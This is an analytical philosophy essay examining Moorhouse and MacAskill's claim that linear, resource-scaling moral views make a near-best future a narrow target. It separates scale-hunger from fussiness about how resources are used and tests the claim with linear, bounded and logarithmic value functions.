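# Wanting more resources and caring how they are used: do linear impartial values make a good future a narrow target?

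## What it means to call a future near the best possible

Impartial moral views rank possible futures by how good they are overall, without favouring any particular person, place or period. Philosophers who work with such views disagree about how many of humanity's possible futures would come close to the best it could achieve. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that on most plausible views very few would. Much of their argument rests on views that make value linear in resources, so that twice as much matter, energy, space and time allows twice as much good. They conclude that linear views are "fussy", their word for any view that makes a near-best future a narrow target, because such a future would have to use almost all the resources within reach, and use them in some very specific way.

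One might doubt this, because someone can want more of a thing without being particular about which kind. A person who would always welcome more music might not care much whether it is Bach or bluegrass. Likewise, a moral view could set no limit on the value of further flourishing and still count a great many ways of flourishing as about equally good.

### Measuring value by gambles

Two people can agree that one future is better than another and still have no idea what it would mean for it to be twice as good. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the phrase a meaning by way of gambles. They fix two points, assigning the best feasible future a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0, where extinction means that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor takes its place. Any other future gets its number from a comparison: it is worth p if having it for certain is exactly as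 good as a gamble with a chance p of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, the collected edition of the series to which the essay belongs, puts this in symbols. With F for the future in question, B for the best feasible future and E for extinction:

v(F) = p exactly when F is as good as the gamble (p chance of B, 1 − p chance of E).

A future that Moorhouse and MacAskill call common-sense utopia makes a good test case. In it, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it, all of them wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they can choose from a wide range of cultures to live in. Science advances without putting the world at risk, bargaining has replaced war, nature on Earth has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. But this society stays within our solar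 system, so it is tiny by astronomical standards.

*How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a short summary of the essay, compares common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance that humanity dies out within a few centuries. Intuitively, the guaranteed utopia seems much better. Anyone who agrees values common-sense utopia at more than 0.1. Their exact figure is the chance of the best feasible future at which they find the two options equally good. If that chance is 80%, they value common-sense utopia at 0.8.

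MacAskill uses the same 0.8 to illustrate views on which value has an upper limit. His illustrative figure for a view without a limit is 0.0001. On that view, a gamble between the best feasible future and extinction would be better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia if the chance of the best future were above one in ten thousand. This is hard to accept. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), which MacAskill wrote with Guive Assadi, reports the intuition that no future, however good, would justify giving up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. Taken at face value, the intuition puts common-sense utopia above 0.001, however good the alternative. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this intuition appealing but ultimately think it is mistaken.

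The measure only compares how good prospects are, so it doesn't imply that anyone should take the gamble. A person could hope for the gamble to come about while thinking it very wrong to impose such a risk on everybody else.

The method does need a view's rankings of gambles to be orderly. Moorhouse and MacAskill borrow four conditions from the expected utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and apply them to overall goodness where the original theory dealt with one person's preferences:

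- Completeness: of any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: a prospect that falls between two others in goodness always matches some gamble between them.
- Independence: mixing the same third prospect, in the same proportion, into both sides of a comparison does not change which side is better.

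If a view meets these conditions, a theorem guarantees that its whole ranking of gambles can be reproduced by assigning numbers to futures. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, so we can set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1.

### The target and its width

Moorhouse and MacAskill place the best feasible future, as distinct from the best conceivable one, at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, according to whichever moral view is being considered. On a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1, a near-best future, or eutopia, has a value above 0.9, and a mostly-great future has a value above 0.5. They don't consider the 0.5 threshold special, because by construction a step from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth exactly as much as a step from 0.45 to 0.55. But the threshold does have a concrete interpretation, since an even bet between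 the best feasible future and extinction is better than the certainty of any future below 0.5.

A percentile is defined relative to a probability distribution, so the definition must specify whose distribution to use. If it were the reader's own at the time of reading, she could never discover that she had been wrong about how good the best feasible future is. MacAskill therefore uses the distribution of a much better informed observer who still cannot predict the outcome of chaotic processes. He also wants the standard to be fixed, so that an action that improved every possible outcome would not raise it.

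The width of the target is the probability that a future is mostly great, given that humanity survives and that people trying to bring about the very best outcome, whatever that turns out to be, exert no more serious pressure on events than they do today. The second condition excludes a surge of effort from people who would switch to any cause that reflection showed to be best, but it allows for a campaigner who works for animals because she cares about animals. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest a probability below 1% as an example of a narrow target.

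These conditions separate the size of the target from the skill of those aiming at it. In the essay's analogy, a ship sails to an uninhabited island, and the size of the island is a separate question from how well the crew navigates. Hitting a narrow target need not be unlikely, all things considered. MacAskill points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them.

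The conditions also make the test stricter than it may look. The benchmark comes from a distribution over all futures, including those in which people aim at the best, but the width counts only futures without that extra effort. If a deliberate attempt at the best outcome has more than one chance in ten thousand of succeeding, its results help set the benchmark against which undirected futures are measured.

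### Linear, bounded and separable value

On a linear view, the most value attainable grows in proportion to resources. The standard example is total utilitarianism, which equates the value of an outcome with the sum of wellbeing in it, so two similar galaxies can support twice as much value as one. In practice the proportion is only approximate, since a larger civilisation might gain from specialisation and trade, and some regions are richer than others. MacAskill expects such effects to even out at very large scales, where the universe looks much the same everywhere. Linearity describes only the maximum value that resources could yield, not how far ordinary uses fall below it.

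On a bounded view, value cannot pass some fixed limit, however many resources there are. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives a formula for one such view, bounded total utilitarianism:

V(o) = f(v₁(o) + v₂(o) + … + vₙ(o)).

Here vᵢ(o) is the wellbeing of individual i in outcome o (zero for anyone who never exists), and f is a function that always increases but never reaches its upper bound. One example is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which rises steeply from 0 and then levels off toward 1.

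Suppose the best feasible future contains 3 units of total wellbeing and a more modest one contains 1 unit. On ordinary total utilitarianism, the modest future is worth one third as much as the best one, so it isn't mostly great. With tanh as f, it is worth tanh(1) divided by tanh(3), or about 0.77 as much, so it is mostly great. The two theories still agree on which of any two certain outcomes is better, because f always increases with total wellbeing. Their rankings differ only for gambles. Because value is defined by gambles, attitudes to risk become part of the value function. This is also why the essay's summary gives "risk-neutral" total utilitarianism, rather than total utilitarianism in general, as its example of a view without an upper limit.

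Value is separable in resources if one can divide an outcome into parcels across space and time, value each parcel on its own, and add up the results to get the value of the whole. For an ordinary total utilitarian, a happy settlement around a distant star adds the same amount whether the rest of the universe is empty or full. With tanh, the first unit of wellbeing adds 0.76 to V and the third adds only 0.03, so a settlement's contribution depends on what else exists. A view that prizes diversity is not separable either, since a second copy of a society adds less than the first. Moorhouse and MacAskill hold that, at large enough scales, linear views are the only separable ones. They mean separability in what ultimately matters. Distant regions might still affect one another through trade, just as the value of a harvest to the world economy depends on what other farmers have grown.

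On a linear view, the amount of resources within reach matters enormously. Ord (2021), in *The edges of our universe*, distinguishes the part of the universe that we can observe from the part that we can affect. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, many galaxies visible today are already out of reach. Gott, Jurić and colleagues (2005), in *A Map of the Universe*, put the limit at a present redshift of 1.69. Light signals and rockets sent from here could never reach galaxies beyond it. Moorhouse and MacAskill count about 20 billion galaxies and about 10²² stars in the affectable universe. Gott and colleagues estimate that our radio signals will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, a fifth as many, but this difference is small compared with the ratios involved.

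On a linear view, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future, assuming that nobody else would have put the other galaxies to extremely good use. Common-sense utopia has the resources of a single star. If the best feasible future uses nearly all the stars within reach, even a perfectly efficient society with one star would achieve only about 10⁻²² of that future's value. The illustrative figure of 0.0001, which stands in for "very small", is therefore too high by about eighteen orders of magnitude.

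### What the measure leaves out

MacAskill acknowledges that completeness is a demanding assumption. Someone might hold that a small civilisation of great artistic depth is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as a vast and merely contented one. On a view like that, there may be no single chance p at which a future and a gamble are equally good, but instead a range, say from 0.3 to 0.7, across which neither is better. The question of whether the future is mostly great then has no answer. MacAskill notes a result by the philosopher Erik Carlson that certain incomplete views still permit measurement on a ratio scale, but he and Moorhouse set such views aside. Some other views are excluded earlier because they deny that outcomes can be impartially better or worse at all.

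The scale also can't represent views on which extinction is best, because it requires the best feasible future to be better than extinction. Suppose that only suffering counts, and that humanity could do nothing to relieve suffering elsewhere in the universe. Then no future with people in it could be better than extinction, and "half as good as the best feasible future, counting from extinction" has no meaning. The scale can still represent views that favour extinction only because of a small chance of something terrible. On those views, the best feasible future is better than extinction, and the terrible futures fall below zero.

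For the views that do fit, very small numbers are easy to misread. Tremlett (2026), in *Better Futures Highlight Week*, invited Effective Altruism Forum readers to put questions to Moorhouse in April 2026. In the resulting *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse worried about a "missing mood" when people state a future's value as a fraction of the best, because it suggests that a future at a hundred-thousandth of the best must be barren or hollow. He called that a mistake, since the joy, freedom and discovery in such a world would be real and could dwarf all the good that people have achieved and enjoyed so far.

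MacAskill mentions a discovery that supports his view. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to appreciate that the affectable universe is over a billion times larger than anyone had thought. On a linear view, that discovery cut the score of every future confined to our solar system by the same factor, even though the people living in those futures would have been exactly as happy as before.

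## Two ways to lose value: too few resources, or resources used badly

A society can fall short of the best feasible future by using only a small share of the resources it could use, or by getting little good out of those it does use. On a linear view, the two shortfalls combine simply.

Let R stand for all the resources within reach, and r for the part that a civilisation puts to use. On average its uses yield e units of value per unit of resources, while the best use would yield e*. The civilisation therefore achieves r × e. If the best feasible future puts everything within reach to the best use, it achieves R × e*. Dividing the first by the second gives the civilisation's value on the scale from extinction to the best feasible future:

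v = (r × e) ÷ (R × e*) = (r ÷ R) × (e ÷ e*) = s × q.

Here s is the share of resources captured, and q is the average value-efficiency of the resources in use, relative to the best use. The average is weighted by resources, so if one project in a thousand uses nine tenths of the matter and energy, that project largely determines q. Harmful uses count as negative. If nine tenths of the resources in use go to the best use and the last tenth produces suffering that is as bad, per unit of resources, as the best use is good, q is 0.8.

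The derivation treats idle resources as worth nothing, which again assumes that nobody else would have put them to excellent use. It also assumes that the benchmark future is near-perfect, although the definition only requires a future at the 99.99th percentile. If even that future captured only 90% of resources and used them at 90% of the best efficiency, every other future's score would be s × q divided by 0.81. This correction is small, but it would be large if even the luckiest futures fell far below what is physically possible.

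MacAskill gave an informal version of this reasoning some months before *No Easy Eutopia* came out. *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025) was a written discussion between five guests and users of the Effective Altruism Forum. One user, OscarD, suggested that if value is linear in resources, many good futures will capture only a very small fraction of the optimal future's value. MacAskill replied on 17 March 2025 that, on "linear-in-resources" views, we could lose most value by capturing a small fraction of the resources available, by using them less efficiently than we could have, or both. He gave no formula, but the first loss corresponds to a low s and the second to a low q.

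Since neither s nor q can exceed 1, a mostly-great future needs both to be above 0.5. Even that isn't enough, because a civilisation with both at 0.7 scores only 0.49. But multiplying two fractions doesn't by itself make the target narrow. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If s and q were the only factors, their product would exceed 0.5 about 15% of the time (0.5 − 0.5 × ln 2 ≈ 0.153), well above the 1% they use as an example of a narrow target. An argument from this formula to a narrow target therefore also needs a reason to think that s or q will rarely be high.

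### Three civilisations on a linear view

The first example is a perfect society around a single star. Its q is 1 and its s is 10⁻²², so its value is 10⁻²². All the loss comes from its small size.

A civilisation that uses 80% of all reachable resources at 80% of the best efficiency leaves the equivalent of four billion galaxies unused and wastes a fifth of the potential of the rest. Its value is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which makes it mostly great, though not a eutopia.

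Finally, if q falls to 10⁻⁹ while that civilisation stays the same size, its value drops to 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. Its typical use of resources then does a billionth as much good as the best use would. In absolute terms, the civilisation still contains as much good as eight trillion perfect star systems would. A total utilitarian would think it vastly better than the perfect society around one star, but would also think it had lost nearly all the value it could have had.

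### One word for two properties

The first and third civilisations both lose almost all achievable value, but for unrelated reasons. Each loss is due to a different feature of a moral view, so it helps to name the two features separately.

M(R) is the most value attainable with an amount R of resources. A view is scale-hungry if M(R) eventually passes any fixed level as R grows. If M(R) always rises but never passes some ceiling, the view is not scale-hungry. Linear views, for which M(R) is proportional to R, are one kind of scale-hungry view.

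A view is fussy about use if, for a fixed amount of resources, most of the likely uses have only a tiny fraction of the best use's value-efficiency. "Likely" means the same here as in the definition of target width.

The word "likely" matters because most physically possible uses of resources are worthless on almost any view. Nearly every arrangement of a house's materials is a heap of rubble, but a family that insists on a roof isn't being fussy, because builders don't arrange materials at random. MacAskill's symposium comment refers to the small percentage of "possible ways of using resources" that come close to the best one, but the essay's main argument concerns likely uses, and the width of the target depends on those.

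Scale-hunger concerns how value changes with the amount of resources, assuming they are put to their best use, while fussiness concerns how value changes with the way a fixed amount is used. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill call both "fussy". They give two ways for a view to be the opposite, "easygoing": it might be "unusually forgiving of moral flaws and errors", or it might be bounded in scale, so that a small fraction of the available resources suffices for most of the value. Their usage is consistent, since "fussy" describes how narrow the target is, whatever the cause. But a reader told that linear views are fussy in this sense could easily mistake this to mean that anyone who holds one must be picky about how people live.

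In the argument itself, Moorhouse and MacAskill do list the two requirements separately, and they point out that a bounded view can be just as exacting about value-efficiency as a linear one. In their summary, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, they also put the claim more cautiously than in the essay, writing that "the most plausible linear views are fussy", which leaves room for a linear view that isn't fussy.

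Suppose, as an intermediate case, that most of the likely uses of resources have 40% of the best use's value-efficiency. A view that implies this isn't fussy about use, since 40% is not a tiny fraction. But if the view is linear, a civilisation that fills the whole affectable universe with typical uses scores only 0.4 and so isn't mostly great. The target might then be narrow even though large civilisations typically achieve a good part of what was possible. The claim that most futures lose nearly all value therefore needs much lower values of s or q than the claim that few futures are mostly great.

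### When scale makes up for poor use

On a linear view, nothing can compensate for a low q, because s can't rise above 1. A bounded view can work differently. Consider

v = 1 − 2^(−x),

where x is the number of star systems in use, counted at the best efficiency. A thousand star systems at a thousandth of the best efficiency count as one. With x = 1 the value is 0.5, with x = 2 it is 0.75, and with x = 10 it is 0.999. The limit of 1 is low by cosmic standards, since a single perfect star system gets halfway there.

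Suppose someone who holds this view also thinks ordinary uses of resources have only a billionth of the best use's value-efficiency. A civilisation that fills all 10²² stars with ordinary uses then has x = 10²² × 10⁻⁹ = 10¹³. Its value falls short of 1 by 2^(−10¹³), which has about three trillion zeros after the decimal point. On the linear view, the same civilisation achieves only a billionth of the possible value.

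Moorhouse and MacAskill write that, on a bounded view, a civilisation can make up for inefficient use by using many more resources, or by "getting things right rarely, but *enough*". The second route works because only the total matters. If one star in a billion is put to the best use and all the others produce nothing of value, x is again 10¹³.

Fussiness still matters for small civilisations on this bounded view. A society with one star, used at a billionth of the best efficiency, has a value of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ and would need more than a billion stars to become mostly great. Anyone who combines a low limit with great fussiness must therefore hope that humanity either spreads across a fair part of a galaxy or happens to find something close to the best use somewhere.

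Compensation also depends on how the view is built. In the comments under *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, OscarD proposed multiplying the average welfare of individuals by a function of their number that levels off. MacAskill replied that this is the simplest kind of "variable-value" view, which the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had originally proposed. Here it matters why efficiency is low. If people live superb lives but each life takes a billion times more resources than necessary, a large enough civilisation can still come close to the limit. But if resources go to beings whose lives are a billionth as good as the best lives, adding more of them never raises the average, so the value stays at a billionth of the best however far the civilisation spreads. Scale makes up for poor use only where quantity can stand in for quality. (Even then, some bounded views count harms separately from goods,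 and on those a very small proportion of harm can keep a huge civilisation from being mostly great.)

### Wanting more without limit and wanting it in proportion

It might seem from the bounded case that fussiness does its damage whenever there is no ceiling on value. But value can grow without limit and still grow very slowly. On a logarithmic view,

v = log(1 + x) ÷ log(1 + 10²²),

with x again the number of star systems counted at the best efficiency. More is always better on this view, and no amount of value is out of reach in principle, so it is scale-hungry. But beyond the first few stars, x has to grow tenfold for each further gain of about 1/22 of the best feasible value. A galaxy of about 10¹¹ stars, perfectly used, is eleven of these steps along the way and has about half the value of 10²² stars. All the other galaxies together add only the other half.

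Using resources badly loses little value for the same reason. Cutting efficiency by a factor of a billion removes nine of the 22 steps. A civilisation that fills every reachable star at q = 10⁻⁹ therefore scores 13/22, about 0.59, and is mostly great. So a view can favour more resources and set extremely strict standards for their use, and still make a good future a wide target, provided that humanity expands.

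The table shows how four futures score on the three functions.

| Future | Linear (s × q) | Logarithmic | Bounded, low limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One star, perfect use | 10⁻²² | 0.014 | 0.5 |
| One galaxy of 10¹¹ stars, perfect use | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.5 | almost 1 |
| 80% of all stars, q = 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.99 | almost 1 |
| 80% of all stars, q = 10⁻⁹ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.59 | almost 1 |

On all three functions, the value of a future depends only on the product s × q. For the future to count as mostly great, this product must exceed 0.5 on the linear view, about 10⁻¹¹ on the logarithmic view and about 10⁻²² on the bounded view.

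The logarithmic figures depend on where the curve begins to flatten. If value grew in proportion to resources up to about a million star systems and logarithmically after that, a galaxy of 10¹¹ stars would score about 0.31 and no longer be near the threshold.

Moorhouse and MacAskill set aside views on which value is unbounded but grows more slowly than resources, such as logarithmic views. They call these views less plausible and fussier than bounded ones. A footnote in MacAskill's collected edition explains that they share most of the problems of bounded views, such as the failure of separability. They also share the main problem of linear views, "fanaticism", which means preferring a small chance of an enormous amount of value to a guarantee of an extremely large amount.

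The second complaint is weaker in practice than in principle. On the logarithmic view above, the best feasible future is only about 73 times as good as a perfect society around one star, so a gamble between that future and extinction is better than the guaranteed society only if the chance of winning exceeds about 1.4%. MacAskill told the symposium that fanaticism wasn't his only worry about linear value. He also found it problematic to give up a guaranteed utopia in the solar system for a 10% chance of one twenty times the size and a 90% chance of extinction. On a linear view, that gamble is twice as good as the guarantee. On the logarithmic view, it is less than half as good if the guaranteed utopia counts as one perfect star system. True fanaticism would return only with far more resources than the affectable universe contains. A one-in-a-thousand chance would be better than a guaranteed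 perfect star system only if the prize were more than around 10³⁰¹ stars.

None of this makes the logarithmic view correct, and its failure of separability is a serious problem. But the reasons for setting it aside concern its plausibility and don't show that it makes the target narrow. As the table shows, Moorhouse and MacAskill are right that it is fussier than a bounded view, but a bounded view is very undemanding.

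Conversely, a view can have an upper limit on value but behave in practice as if it had none. If we replace x with x/10³⁰ in the bounded formula, it takes 10³⁰ perfect star systems to get halfway to the limit. Across the 10²² stars within reach, value is almost exactly proportional to resources, and a perfectly used galaxy of 10¹¹ stars has only about 10⁻¹¹ of the best feasible value. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, another guest in Tremlett's symposium, raised this possibility. He asked why it should matter whether extra resources have diminishing value. He suggested that the important question is whether we could realise futures many orders of magnitude better than the default, and we still could if value levelled off at a high enough point. MacAskill accepted this in principle. But he thought that people who believe in an upper limit do so because of common-sense intuition, which puts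 the limit so low that a utopia in our own solar system would already be more than halfway there.

The width of the target depends on how value grows between one star and 10²², not on whether value has a limit beyond anything we could reach. The closer that growth is to proportional, the more a future loses through small size or poor use. If value grew faster than resources, the losses would be worse. For example, if value were proportional to the square of x, the civilisation at 0.64 would drop to 0.41 and no longer be mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill find such views very implausible. Among other things, these views would favour accepting a high risk of extinction for a chance of settling space slightly faster.

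### The four combinations, and the chance of wide expansion

The next table pairs a linear view, and a bounded view with a low limit, with each of the two attitudes to how resources are used. The bounded rows assume that having more resources can make up for using them badly, and that small amounts of harm do not cancel large amounts of good.

| View | What a mostly-great future needs | Target width |
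|---|---|---|
| Linear, fussy about use | Most reachable resources in use, and most of them at or very near the best use | Narrow |
| Linear, many uses nearly as good as the best | Well over half of reachable resources in use, in any of many ways | About the chance of very wide expansion |
| Bounded, fussy about use | A star system or two near the best use, or a vast number of poorly used ones | Wide if far expansion or occasional near-best use is likely, otherwise narrow |
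| Bounded, many uses nearly as good as the best | A star system or two, used reasonably well | Wide |

A logarithmic view falls between the linear and bounded rows. It requires at least a galaxy's worth of well-used stars, or many more stars used less well.

The word "fussy" tends to obscure the case in the second row. Someone might think that almost any free and happy society uses resources about as well as possible, and still conclude that most futures fall far short because they use too few resources. If typical uses have 80% of the best use's efficiency, a future is mostly great only if s exceeds 0.625. On this view, the width of the target depends largely on an empirical question, namely how likely a surviving humanity is to use more than about five eighths of all the resources within reach.

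Moorhouse and MacAskill write that if humanity survives, widespread settlement of other star systems "looks feasible, and even likely", and they cite work by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg on how a civilisation could spread between galaxies. They add that if AI drives an explosive expansion of industry, settlement could begin within years or decades. Nick Beckstead, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reached a more tentative conclusion in a preliminary review. He found that the obstacles to interstellar colonisation all had proposed solutions, or arguments that they weren't insurmountable. He suspected that deeper study would further support the view that colonisation will eventually be possible, but warned that he was new to the area and had relied heavily on interviews and Wikipedia.

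A civilisation can settle other star systems without capturing most of what it could reach. If it filled the entire Milky Way and stopped there, its s would still be tiny. Speed also matters. If the best feasible future spreads at close to the speed of light, a civilisation whose probes maintain only 80% of that speed gets 80% as far in every direction, and so reaches about half the volume (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Even if it used everything it reached perfectly, its future would barely be mostly great.

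One reason to expect a high s is that people don't need moral reasons to expand. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the first waves of settlement will capture essentially all the resources that will ever be available to us. They consider a rule that lets whoever arrives first claim what they find. If star systems are easier to defend than to attack, the first wave of the fastest self-replicating probes could permanently control nearly everything. People who wanted power or security for themselves might therefore race to expand without considering the overall good.

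But a civilisation can control resources without using them, and s counts only resources in use. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a world that divides distant resources equally among everyone alive, with little room for trade, so that many go to people who have no use for them. They also note that on some environmentalist or suffering-focused views, the only good outcome might be to keep most of the accessible cosmos as a permanent nature preserve. If people with these views prevailed, s could stay close to zero even in a civilisation with the technology to go anywhere.

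Elsewhere in the essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill say that if a bigger society doesn't make existing people better off, most people may not want one, and that great scale is then "not destined to happen by default". This is compatible with their view that settlement is likely, because a civilisation could spread to many stars and still leave most of its reachable resources idle. But they give no probability that humanity will use most of the resources it can reach. On a linear view that accepts many uses of resources, whether the target is narrow depends on that probability. The target would be far from narrow if the chance were one in three, but at one in a thousand it would be narrow even if the view counted almost any use as good.

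## Does linear value make the target narrow? The argument step by step

On a linear view, a mostly-great future must use most of the resources within reach. Whether it must also use them in one particular way is a separate matter. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that it must. Set out in steps, their argument is this:

1. Linear value is separable at large scales, so the value of the whole is the sum of the values of its parts.
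2. So some single arrangement of resources is the most value-efficient, and the best possible outcome repeats it as many times as it can.
3. Only a small fraction of the likely uses of resources achieve more than half of that arrangement's value-efficiency.
4. So a future is mostly great only if most available resources go to almost exactly the best use.

If all four steps hold, and nobody makes a special effort to find and promote the best use of resources, reaching a mostly-great future would take extraordinary luck. The argument depends mostly on the third step, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call "very plausible".

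### Why there is a best use

Suppose we divide all reachable resources into N similar parcels. On a separable view, the value of the whole is

V = u(a₁) + u(a₂) + … + u(a_N),

where aᵢ is the way parcel i is arranged. The function u is the same for every parcel, because an impartial view doesn't favour one place over another. Each term is largest when its parcel has the arrangement a* that scores highest on u. The sum is therefore largest when every parcel has that arrangement, and its maximum is N × u(a*). Doubling the number of parcels doubles the maximum, so a separable view is also linear.

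Linearity, however, doesn't imply separability. A linear view only requires the most value attainable to grow in proportion to resources. For example, a view might take total wellbeing and reduce it by some percentage when galaxies are unequally happy. There is no reduction when all galaxies are equally happy, so the maximum still doubles when resources double. But the amount of good that one happy galaxy adds depends on how happy the others are, so the view isn't separable. Moorhouse and MacAskill have additive views like total utilitarianism in mind, and for those the first step is true by definition.

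The best arrangement could be almost any size. They suggest it might be a planet that lasts for an epoch, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer no bigger than a sugar cube. A footnote in MacAskill's collected edition credits Carl Shulman with introducing the word "hedonium" for the arrangement that yields the most pleasure per unit of resources. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses "valorium" for the equivalent under any theory of value.

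MacAskill and Assadi point out that, according to the most widely accepted physical theories, matter and energy in the accessible universe can be arranged in only a finite (though astronomically large) number of ways, which means that some arrangement must have the highest score. If there were infinitely many arrangements, there might be no best one, because scores could rise through ½, ⅔, ¾ and so on without end. Several arrangements could tie for the highest score, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think an exact tie unlikely.

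They are probably right about exact ties, but near ties matter far more. If a completely different use scored 0.999, there would still be only one best use, but filling the universe with the second-best use would lose almost nothing.

### A linear view that accepts every likely use

This makes it easy to construct a linear view on which the third step is false. Let the value-efficiency of a use of resources be

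e = 0.7 + 0.3t

if it supports a society of free and happy people, and 0 if it doesn't. Here t runs from 0 to 1 and measures, say, how fully the members of the society develop their talents. Suppose that exactly one arrangement achieves t = 1, and that surviving people would be likely to use resources only for free and happy societies of one kind or another. Then every likely use scores between 0.7 and 1.

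This flat view is linear, because twice the resources allow twice the value. It is also separable and has a single best use of resources. It implies that almost all physically possible arrangements of matter are worthless, since hardly any support a society. Yet every likely use is more than half as good as the best. A civilisation that uses more than five sevenths of all reachable resources will have a mostly-great future whichever likely use it chooses (0.7 × 5/7 = 0.5).

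The third step therefore doesn't follow from the first two. But a total utilitarian would find the flat view hard to accept, because it implies that likely societies would draw similar amounts of value from a given star. If one society fits a million times as many equally happy people around each star as another does, a total utilitarian will rate it a million times as efficient.

Moorhouse and MacAskill support the third step mainly by arguing that value-efficiency is fat-tailed, like wealth and city sizes. In a fat-tailed distribution, extreme cases are much more common than under a bell curve, and a few lie far above the rest. But we can't infer from a fat tail alone how many uses are at least half as value-efficient as the best, because that depends on how fat the tail is. *Beyond Existential Risk* makes this point about a closely related claim.

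A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of value-efficiency follows a bell curve, illustrates the problem. Its spread depends on σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm. Let a use at the 99.99th percentile stand for the best use. If σ is 0.1, so that most uses lie within about 10% of the median, over 99.9% of uses are more than half as good as the best. If σ is 0.3, about 8% are, and if σ is 1, only about one in 800 is. (The example leaves out harmful uses. MacAskill and Assadi note that value-efficiency can be negative, which an ordinary log-normal distribution doesn't allow.)

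### From rare uses to rare futures

Even if few uses come within half of the best, it doesn't follow that most resources must go to the best one. Suppose typical uses have 40% of the best use's value-efficiency and a civilisation uses everything within reach. If it puts a fraction f of its resources to the best use and the rest to typical uses, its value is

f + 0.4 × (1 − f) = 0.4 + 0.6f.

This exceeds 0.5 as soon as f exceeds one sixth, so the civilisation can devote just under five sixths of its resources to ordinary purposes and still have a mostly-great future. If ordinary uses were nearly worthless, f would have to be about a half. So the fourth step holds only if the view is fussy about use, whereas the third step is only that most likely uses are less than half as good as the best.

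The phrase "almost exactly" adds a claim about similarity. Uses that are more than half as good as the best might be rare and still have little in common. Great novels, for example, are a small fraction of all books, but they aren't minor variants of one novel. Moorhouse and MacAskill partly allow for this by referring to the most valuable "kind(s)" of thing.

Finally, the argument moves from a claim about uses in its third step to a conclusion about futures. Suppose one likely use of resources in ten is as good as the best and the other nine are worthless. If a vast number of groups choose independently, about a tenth of all resources will go to the best use in nearly every future, so almost no future will be mostly great. But if a single culture spreads across the reachable universe and every settlement copies its way of life, everything will go to the best use in about one future in ten.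 The proportion of good uses is the same in both cases, but the second gives a 10% chance of a great future, well above the 1% in the essay's example.

### Possible uses and likely uses

A footnote to the third step, in MacAskill's collected edition, adds that the vast majority of possible uses of resources seem to have essentially no value. The essay's main text similarly says that the range of things future beings could do with resources is astronomical. Both observations are surely correct, but they are compatible with the flat view, and the third step is about the uses that future people are likely to choose.

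In *Beyond Existential Risk*, published in January 2026, five months after the essay, MacAskill and Assadi call it spurious to argue that because the best use of resources is far better than almost all possible uses, it is also far better than almost all likely ones. By the same reasoning, they say, General Motors would be extremely unlikely to produce a functioning car, because almost no way of organising matter produces one.

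The essay doesn't rely on this inference. It discusses likely uses and offers other evidence that their value is fat-tailed. But the worthlessness of most possible arrangements of matter doesn't make the third step obvious, because that step is about likely uses.

The analogy also has limits. General Motors makes cars because it wants to make cars, so how well the comparison applies depends on how closely what future people want matches what is valuable. People who want their children to be happy will probably use resources in ways that make their children happy. But a company that sets out to build cars may build ones that run well and are still far worse than the best car that could be made from the same materials. So the analogy gives us a reason to expect likely uses of resources to have some value, but it doesn't show how close to the best they will come.

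The two works also use different probability distributions. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a distribution over futures without any new surge of moral effort. MacAskill and Assadi consider a distribution over uses of resources, which they call D. It is the distribution of future value-efficiency that present evidence best supports, assuming no near-term extinction. They include in D the effects of people who deliberately try to maximise the good, and expect them to add some probability at the very top of the range. They expect a much smaller number of people who try to maximise the bad to add some at the bottom.

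They then derive two further distributions from D:

- D* contains only uses with positive value, and leaves out any use that is at least 90% as efficient as the 99.9th percentile of D.
- D° contains only uses that are at least 90% as efficient as the most efficient use in D.

They examine a claim they call Extremity of the Best, which says that uses in D* are on average less than a thousandth as efficient as those in D°. They think we should be agnostic about it. We can be agnostic about that claim without being agnostic about whether a linear view makes the target narrow. If ordinary uses of resources were on average 1% as good as the best, Extremity of the Best would be false, but a future made up of ordinary uses would still be nowhere near mostly great.

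The claim could also be true in a world where mostly-great futures are common. Suppose 60% of resources will go to the best use, because many people deliberately seek it, and the rest will go to uses a ten-thousandth as good. D* then contains only the poor uses, so Extremity of the Best holds. But a civilisation that divided all reachable resources in these proportions would score about 0.6. Moorhouse and MacAskill's condition excludes that case if the people seeking the best use are responding to a new surge of moral effort, while D includes it.

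### What uncertainty can and can't establish

Someone might reply that we don't need to know whether value-efficiency is fat-tailed. Moorhouse and MacAskill write that if you are uncertain whether it is, your expected distribution is fat-tailed anyway. They cite the economist Martin Weitzman's work on catastrophic climate change as an example.

This is correct as probability theory. If we average a thin-tailed distribution with a fat-tailed one, the thin one contributes almost nothing far out in the tail, so the average falls away as slowly as the fat one. But we can only average quantities that share a unit. When the uncertainty is moral, the two distributions are based on different views about what matters, and these views don't come with a common unit of value.

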